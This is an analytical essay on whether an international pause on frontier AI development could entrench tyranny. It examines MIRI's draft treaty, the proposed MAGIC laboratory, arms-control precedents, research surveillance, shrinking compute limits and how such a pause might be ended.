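Suppose the council's decisions have to be unanimous, and each member independently has a 30% chance of agreeing to an abuse of power and an 80% chance of agreeing to dismiss a director-general who deserves it. Adding members would then make the council less likely to approve an abuse, but also less likely to make a deserved dismissal.

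| Council members | Chance that an abuse gets approved | Chance that a bad director gets dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% |
| 2 | 9% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 33% |
| 10 | Less than 0.001% | 11% |

A large council would rarely approve a new abuse, but it would also struggle to stop an existing one, so what happens when members can't agree is very important. The thirty-day limit on emergency changes is a good rule because a deadlock ends the official's extra power instead of extending it. The figures also overstate the protection a council offers. The United States and China might both gain from keeping other countries behind, and then a second veto would add very little protection.

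### One laboratory for the whole world

MAGIC, the international consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, would go much further. It would be the only organisation allowed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most things about as well as people can. Member countries would ban everyone else from training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit that MIRI's researchers chose two years later. At first, cloud-computing companies would enforce the ban, since they already track how much computation their customers use. Later, members would track the chips and refuse to sell them to countries that didn't join.

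The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4. Its scientists would try to build equally capable systems that people can understand and prove safe. They would move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded, and otherwise would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific tools like AlphaFold to come first, and hope that general AI able to do much of the world's work will follow. Members would share the benefits.

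This gives the pause a way to end, but one organisation would decide what is safe, build it and keep everyone else from doing the same, which is the sanctioned monopoly Ball fears. The head of MAGIC would hold much the same position as the director of Project Prometheus in Forethought's story of a coup, but would hold it under a treaty made for the sake of safety.

The laboratory's secrecy would make outside supervision difficult. Scientists would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and risk prison if they disclosed secrets. After leaving, they couldn't work on similar projects. The laboratory would vet its findings before sharing them even with researchers from member countries, because a method for getting more out of a small model might make a large one dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries join the ban but only a few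 people take part in the most advanced research.

The United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. This example should trouble anyone worried about tyranny, because the secrecy kept the details from Harry Truman, the elected vice-president, until he became president, but failed to stop Soviet spies from obtaining the design of the bomb in 1945.

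*Taking control* (2023), which develops the proposal further, promises "democratic oversight" and says that innovation would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts judged it safe. But leaders would find it hard to overrule the laboratory about a system that only its staff could study. Some of those leaders would also be dictators. Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would appoint or dismiss the head of MAGIC, or who could use force against a country that built a rival. These omissions matter more for a laboratory than for an inspectorate, because the laboratory might eventually own AI that could help its managers resist dismissal.

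A milder version of the proposal would use a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. That would make it harder for one person to control everything and would probably speed up safety research, though secrets would be harder to keep. Even the single laboratory would have a public purpose and staff from many countries. That could make it safer than a race in which one company wins and answers to nobody, but it is much harder to argue that it would be safer than a halt with inspectors.

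### What arms-control bodies have been able to do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not using civilian nuclear material for bombs, is the usual model for a modest pause institution. It monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Its staff must keep industrial secrets and can face criminal penalties for leaking them. The agency has no bombs or soldiers, and it depends on governments for much of its information about secret programmes. For example, intelligence from member countries helped it uncover Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

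But the limits on the agency have not restrained powerful countries. The treaty behind most of its inspections let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites without going through the agency, and the United States joined in nine days later. A weak inspectorate can therefore be harmless itself and still be part of a system that favours powerful countries.

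The larger difference between nuclear nonproliferation and an AI pause is how much failure each can tolerate. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it and built them too, and the world has survived so far. Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence would be too many. If 20 groups tried to build one and the authorities had a 95% chance of stopping each, they would stop all 20 only about 36% of the time. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 20, they would need about a 99.5% chance of stopping each. An institution that must never fail always has a reason to ask for more power than the IAEA has ever had.

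The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors stronger powers, because a member country can request a surprise inspection of any site in another member country. Under the convention, governments have declared 97 facilities for making chemical weapons, and inspectors have confirmed that most of them were destroyed. Scher and colleagues modelled their surprise inspections on the convention's, but nobody knows how well such inspections work in a real dispute, because no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The treaty on biological weapons has no effective inspections, and Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years despite having signed it.

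The convention's history also shows that a powerful member can get an inspectorate's head removed. In 2002, the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the first head of the organisation that carries out the chemical inspections. An international tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful, but he did not get his job back. The MIRI draft might be more transparent about this power, because it explicitly lets the council recall the director-general. But the inspectors would be no more independent of the countries they most need to inspect.

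### Why nobody took over the atom

A closer precedent for MAGIC is a failed plan that the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. He proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect and license the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and the great powers could not use their vetoes to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

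The Soviet Union objected to the inspections in the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and to the loss of its veto. It wanted countries to destroy their bombs before international controls began. The UN never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The same disputes would probably arise over MAGIC. The leading country would want to keep its best models until it trusted the new laboratory, and the others would see little reason to accept controls while it kept them. The MIRI draft avoids the quarrel over vetoes by giving one to each of the two leading powers, which leaves it unable to punish either. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to join a body strong enough to coerce them. A treaty is therefore less likely to grow directly into a world government than some critics fear, at least while both countries remain strong,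 but it is also less likely to hold if one of them decides to leave.

The comparison fails because the two institutions would own different things. Even if Baruch's authority had controlled all the world's uranium, it would still have needed loyal people to guard it, run the mines and govern anyone who resisted. An AI laboratory's main product could do some of that work itself. Thieves could also copy a model far more easily than they could seize a mine, which gives the laboratory a better excuse for secrecy. Companies own most advanced AI and would have to give it up, whereas governments already owned the important nuclear facilities in 1946.

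### How atomic secrecy enlarged executive power

A pause would require international institutions, and each country would also have to police its own people. Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for restricting AI research. The law made information about building atomic weapons or producing nuclear material secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless a government commission chose to release it. A private scientist could therefore create a state secret by accident, and officials decided what people could publish on these subjects.

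Courts have never fully settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government won a temporary order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information came out elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech.

Officials gained similar powers over other technologies. Since 1951, federal agencies have been able to forbid inventors to publish or use inventions that affect national security, and they have imposed hundreds of these orders on cryptography patents. Until 1996, the government also used arms-export rules to restrict private companies' work on encryption. The executive branch made decisions that would normally belong to editors, inventors and courts, often using evidence the public could not see.

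This is good evidence that research controls outlast the emergency that produced them and can spread to other fields, but weak evidence that they lead to tyranny, since the United States remained a democracy throughout. Controls on AI might also reach many more people. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a better training method can look like ordinary mathematics or software until somebody tries it. Under the MIRI draft, an international office would decide which research to forbid and which to monitor, and it could revise those decisions as technology changed, so its reach might grow.

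### Which safeguards would help?

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, giving powers an end date and requiring transparency. American experience with nuclear power supports dividing oversight. One commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because the two jobs conflicted. A pause could likewise assign chip inspections and exemptions to separate bodies, and keep both independent of anyone who builds models. MAGIC could not do this without abandoning its basic design. Separation would also achieve little if the same two governments appointed and paid everybody, as they would under the MIRI draft.

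A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless the members renew it, is the most direct protection against permanent rule. The MIRI draft has no such clause and would last indefinitely. Adding one would mean that the United States and China both had to agree to continue the pause, rather than to end it. But this would make the pause fragile. If the treaty expired every five years and each country had a 95% chance of voting to renew it each time, the pause would have only about a two-in-three chance of lasting 25 years. If it lapsed while superintelligence was still dangerous, the race would restart.

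A better compromise might be to keep the training limit but let the more dangerous powers expire. For example, the authority to redefine forbidden research could end every two years unless legislatures renewed it, while the inspectorate kept its authority to count chips.

Courts could help people whom officials treat unfairly. The MIRI draft sends disputes between countries to the council, so the United States and China could end up judging their own cases. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages countries to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice. The draft gives a scientist or company no international court to appeal to, though national courts could still hear complaints about how their own government enforced the treaty. Scher and colleagues want a country to explain suspicious activity within five days, because AI advances quickly. Judges could rarely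 act that fast, but they could lift a restriction later and award compensation. To do this properly, they would need access to the secret evidence. Even then, winning may not undo the damage, as Bustani's case shows.

Published rules would be cheaper and would work sooner. Anyone can check a planned training run against a limit of 10^24 FLOP, whereas an exemption for whatever the director-general considers safe leaves room for favouritism. The technical body could publish the beneficiary, the size of the run and the reasons for every exemption without revealing any code. The public could then see if American and Chinese military contractors received most of them. The IAEA publishes detailed reports while keeping industrial secrets, so confidentiality is a poor reason to publish nothing.

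### Could ordinary people supervise a pause?

All these safeguards rely on governments to restrain institutions that governments created. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants to involve the public directly. In September 2026, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues that slowing the race doesn't require a world power. Rivals need a way to verify that the others are holding back, and a witness they all believe. Evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies hire them and they apply the companies' own definitions of danger.

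A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery to reflect the population, who hear evidence and make recommendations. Its members would be harder to capture than permanent officials because they serve temporarily and have no careers in an AI agency to protect. An assembly is therefore a possible answer to Carlsmith's complaint that no neutral party exists.

An assembly of a few hundred ordinary people from around the world would not solve his problem with secrets, because its members would be easy targets for spies. Most of them also could not judge a safety case without help, so whoever chose their expert advisers would have a lot of influence over what they decided. An assembly would be much better suited to questions of value, such as how to weigh patients alive today against future generations. That question divided the official who would have waited two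 years from the one who would have waited five.

A month earlier, Landemore had proposed a broader process in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology. Smaller groups would then discuss the results online, and local and national assemblies would lead up to a global one. She thinks the United Nations would be its natural host. The scale is not absurd, since Meta organised online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022.

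Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users don't represent everyone, that a few companies would control the models that summarised their answers, and that those models' values are often more extreme than the average person's. The final document would also have no legal force. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but which still gives people a standard to hold them to. Such moral pressure would help least against a pause institution whose leaders had stopped caring about their reputation. To restrain them, the treaty would have to give the assembly a specific power, such as dismissing the director-general or refusing to renew emergency powers, and governments would have to obey the assembly's decisions.

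Governments are currently discussing much weaker measures. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that nations must agree that humans should always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to promote a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

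None of those three measures alone would let anyone stop a training run, so the compact is neither a pause nor much of a threat to liberty. The independent checks could still be the start of an inspectorate. The United States and China, both G20 members, would first have to agree on who appoints the people doing the checking.

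## Would enforcement grow more intrusive, and could it be ended?

A pause institution might start with modest powers and then expand them. As Matthew Barnett warned, better methods let the same chips do more every year, so the authorities would have to keep lowering their limits or restrict research. They might face that choice quickly under the MIRI draft, which would exempt anyone with sixteen or fewer H100 chips.

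### How the limit shrinks

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. They conclude that the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor would shrink just as fast. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about 5 after one year (16 ÷ 3), about 2 after two years (16 ÷ 9) and 0.6 after three (16 ÷ 27), which would put anyone with a single H100 over the limit.

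At the same rate, the limit would next reach home computers. It would cover a good one, with a third of an H100's power, after about three and a half years, and one with a tenth of an H100's power a little over a year later.

The limits on training have the same weakness. If a model takes sixteen H100s two years to train today, then after three years of progress at this rate, the same chips could train it in less than a month.

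The authorities might not have to lower the limits straight away. Scher and colleagues set them below the level they consider dangerous, partly to leave room for better methods. But the margin is small. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the draft allows, so after one year's progress a developer could match it within the limit. Scher and colleagues already say the chip limit might have to drop from sixteen to eight, and at that rate of progress the cut would be needed within eight months.

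Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together with better methods, this would cut the cost of reaching a given ability almost fourfold each year. An ability that takes $500,000 worth of chips to reach today would take about $8,400 worth in three years. The draft would ban research on better AI chips, which might stop the hardware gains.

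Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors could plan for a steady decline in the computation needed, but if someone secretly made another discovery of that size, the limit might be obsolete before the inspectors noticed.

### How fast are methods improving?

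The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also relies on a 2024 study and gives a range of two to six times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about six times a year but uses three in its calculations to be conservative.

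| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Limit after one year (H100s) | After two years | After three years | Time until the limit reaches a good home computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5.6 years |
| Threefold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.5 years |
| Sixfold | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 2.2 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the limit would reach home computers in under six years, and Scher and colleagues want a pause that could last for decades.

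*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks the trend more directly by comparing models trained with similar amounts of computation. The typical gain was about 0.4 units a year on the paper's own scale of ability. A fixed limit on computation would therefore not have stopped models from improving. But nobody was restricting research in those years, and a pause might slow progress considerably.

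There is some evidence that it would. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in computation may explain most of the apparent improvement in methods. Two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. Developers were also using about four times as much computation each year, so methods seemed to improve steadily even though much of the gain came from using them at a larger scale.

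If this is right, a ban on large training runs would itself slow progress, and the threefold figure would be much too high for someone with sixteen chips. The evidence is partly extrapolated, so it doesn't settle the matter. Matthew Barnett took nearly the opposite view in 2023, writing that small experiments and shared ideas sustain most progress in algorithms. The disagreement matters for civil liberties because the authorities could enforce a pause mostly by inspecting chips if progress depends on scale, but would have to police research as well if it depends on small experiments.

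Even a large slowdown in progress might not be enough for a very long pause. If progress continued at a quarter of the threefold-a-year pace, the limit would be low enough to cover a good home computer after about 14 years. That would be a problem for a thirty-year pause, though not for a five-year one.

### Policing research instead of home computers

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say doing so would in any case be "certainly not morally desirable". They would restrict research instead, so that home computers never become dangerous. They admit this is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make a long pause work.

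Their draft would restrict research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and work on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it didn't advance general AI. Member countries could not fund, host, teach or publish anything that officials classed as prohibited.

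Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in related fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present. They would track where former AI researchers worked and could place auditors inside organisations that seemed especially risky. Intelligence services would look for secret projects. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation and, if needed, asylum for themselves and their families.

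Critics find monitoring research more troubling than inspecting chips. An inspector can count chips without learning much about their owner, but to find out whether a mathematician is working on a forbidden training method, officials have to know what she is writing and whom she discusses it with. Carlsmith, who supports efforts to restrain AI, thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that no secret research was happening would be "much scarier" than that needed to control chips.

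The number of people under observation could also grow. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. But they say governments could extend the monitoring to engineers who design and make chips, and the main companies in that industry employ about a million people. They also acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a completely different kind of AI. Chip inspectors could not find such a group, so a government determined to find it would have to watch many people who had done nothing wrong.

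Some of the draft's methods are milder than this suggests. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law, so ending public funding and publication would stop a lot of work without spying. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. In 1994, several countries set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills. The protections for whistleblowers would give individuals some power against their own governments, since a country that punished them would be breaking the treaty.

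However, the penalties could be severe. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A dictatorship would also have the same duty as a democracy to track its scientists, which would give it a respectable reason to question those it already distrusted.

Max Hodak's phrase "an exhaustive surveillance state", which Constantin reported, overstates what the draft would do at first. It would become more accurate if the research ban failed and governments extended enforcement to home computers.

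Governments may need to monitor how people use AI before they need to monitor people's computers. The draft mainly restricts training, but Scher and colleagues warn that if a model could already do most AI research by itself, the authorities would also need more invasive controls on what people asked it to do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously good enough for this to matter much. That view is harder to defend now that Amodei says AI is advancing faster mainly because it has become better at building its successors. A pause that began in 2027 might therefore need to be more intrusive from the start than the one in the draft.

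Enforcement might become less intrusive for companies with data centres while becoming more intrusive for researchers. Scher and colleagues think that two to five years of work on secure chips could let inspectors monitor them remotely. Owners of small clusters would then no longer have to move them into shared facilities, and fewer inspectors would need to be on site.

### How soon a secret project could catch up

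How closely governments would have to watch researchers depends partly on how long a secret project would take to become dangerous. Carlsmith estimates that a project with 10% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Both estimates assume that better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months. The first project needs methods ten times as efficient, which takes 3.3 halvings, and the second needs methods a hundred times as efficient, which takes 6.6.

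These figures are uncertain. Across Ho and colleagues' confidence interval, the smaller project could take from less than three years to almost eight to catch up. The calculation also assumes that a secret project could improve its methods as fast as the whole field did when researchers shared their results. Having fewer researchers and less computing power for experiments would slow the project down, though Carlsmith notes that automated research could speed it up.

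He is fairly optimistic about enforcement within one country. Governments already forbid some research on dangerous viruses and chemical weapons, and a serious legal ban deters most people. It is much harder for the United States or China to be sure that the other's government isn't secretly sponsoring forbidden research. So he has more confidence in a pause of a few years than in one lasting decades, which he thinks could fail because research is hard to restrict.

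This makes a short pause safer for civil liberties as well as easier to enforce. If a secret project would need several years to catch up, governments could pause for two or three years without knowing what every researcher was doing.

### Temporary bans that became permanent

Governments might plan a short pause and then fail to end it. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett sorts past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans.

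The pauses that ended include a voluntary halt to some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, a partial halt to genetic screening that the FDA imposed in 2013, and a 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The pauses that lasted include bans on human cloning and on editing genes that people pass to their children. He also counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as lasting, because a 1963 treaty made the ban on tests above ground permanent.

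His most worrying example is Germany's moratorium on nuclear power. The government announced it after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and meant it to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. He adds that a government can stop a technology without formally banning it. Americans are still allowed to build nuclear plants, but regulators have kept adding requirements, and US nuclear capacity has barely changed since 1990.

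These cases show that a temporary ban can become permanent, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because Barnett chose a few well-known examples. Some also fit his argument less well than they first appear to. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, so the 1958 moratorium collapsed before the treaty replaced it. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which were hard to detect, so the nuclear powers could keep developing weapons. Germany had already decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the moratorium returned the country to a policy many voters wanted.

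The genetic engineering case suggests that a pause is easier to end when there is something specific to replace it. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed on guidelines that let most experiments resume and prohibited a few especially dangerous ones. Barnett doubts that AI developers will have anything similar, since he thinks they could not prove their systems safe. He also expects a long pause to become harder to end, because people may keep postponing the restart for fear of a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

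### Would people want to start again?

Katja Grace (2026), who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers that MIRI's draft cites, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that this worry is badly exaggerated and that there is little risk of AI development staying stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear this to someone who is on fire but won't let anyone put it out, in case they can never get warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she says, future people are unlikely to forget about it. She also finds it odd to assume that people today can make this decision sensibly but their successors can't. She says the opposite view seems so strange to her that she may be missing something.

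The money at stake supports her view. Few people stood to get rich from human cloning, so there was little pressure to allow it. But companies have invested enormous sums in AI, and any country that resumed first could gain a great advantage. Barnett argues that this pressure would make countries want to break a pause. If it were strong enough to wreck the pause, it would probably also be strong enough to persuade governments to lift it.

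However, Grace's argument works only if future people are free to choose. Citizens of a democracy can vote for a party that promises to end a pause, but people living under officials they can't remove may want AI back and have no way to get it. A government powerful enough to keep every company and rival from training better models for decades might also be able to ignore public demand. Her argument is therefore a good answer to the fear that society will lose interest, but a weaker answer to the fear of tyranny.

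Three weeks after Grace's post, wolajacy (2026) took the other side on the forum LessWrong. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* argues that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a period in which investors abandon the field. Recent progress has depended on ever larger investments, and investors lose confidence easily, so the momentum might be hard to recover. Only the slow improvement of computer chips would then keep AI advancing. To wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

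An AI winter would delay AI's benefits, but it might make a pause less oppressive. With little money to be made, fewer companies would try to evade the rules and fewer researchers would need watching. A slow recovery would also reduce the danger of a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which worries both Barnett and Belrose. The same pause is therefore unlikely to produce both the winter that wolajacy fears and the police state that Barnett describes.

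### Who could end MIRI's pause?

Public demand would matter only if someone had the authority to act on it. Because the MIRI draft's council acts only by consensus, either Washington or Beijing could keep the limits on the whole world by refusing to relax them. Scher and colleagues consider the consensus rule a strength because it protects the limits from short-term political pressure.

Leaving the treaty would not free a country from the pause. It would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could still attack the project. Scher and colleagues made these terms stricter than those of past treaties because they think one country's departure could restart the race. They also mention stronger measures they left out of the draft,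 such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

For a small country, such a pause would be close to permanent unless the United States and China changed their minds. Those two would be harder to hold to it. The 1987 treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles had no end date either, but the United States left in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it. So a pause between the great powers is more likely to end in a dispute than to last forever against the wishes of one of them. The risk that it becomes permanent is greatest if both governments come to like the powers it gives them.

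The draft's conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as expert agreement on alignment methods, also leave a lot to judgement. A government that wanted to keep its powers could cite scientists who were not yet convinced as a reason to keep the restrictions. Carlsmith warns against standards as high as a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement, because waiting has its own risks.

### How the balance changes with time

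A longer pause gives people more time to make advanced AI safe and to prevent anyone from using it to seize power. Barnett expects these benefits to shrink as the pause goes on, because researchers and governments will probably do the easiest and most useful work first. The danger from enforcement may grow, as the authorities have to watch smaller computers and more people.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that racing carries a 20% risk of lasting tyranny, and that each year of a pause cuts the risk after it by 15% of what remains. Enforcing the pause adds a 0.2% risk in the first year. That yearly risk either stays the same, because inspectors never have to go beyond data centres, or doubles every five years as surveillance spreads. The total risk includes the danger both during and after the pause.

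| Length of the pause | Total risk if the yearly enforcement risk stays the same | Total risk if it doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 20% | 20% |
| 2 years | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| 5 years | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 years | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| 20 years | 4.7% | 19% |

Whether surveillance spreads makes little difference during the first five years of a pause, but after twenty years its spread cancels almost all the benefit of pausing. If surveillance spreads, the total risk is lowest after about ten years, although different assumptions would change that figure greatly. The example also favors a pause because it assumes that governments use the time to guard against concentrated power. If they don't, the later risk never falls, and every additional year makes tyranny more likely.

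Judged only by the risk of tyranny, the case for a pause of a few years is much stronger than the case for one of a few decades. People who mainly fear losing control of AI have reason to accept a longer pause, since they would also count the lives it might save. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be long enough to solve alignment. They would rather prepare for a long halt and end it early than run out of time.

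Governments could start with chip inspections and add a research ban only if AI methods kept improving. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would already be testing the models that developers trained within the limits. If those models became more capable each year, the limits would be losing their effect, and legislatures could then decide openly whether a longer pause was worth policing research. Scher and colleagues want the research ban from the start because they fear that a sudden discovery, like the transformer, would leave no time for that debate.
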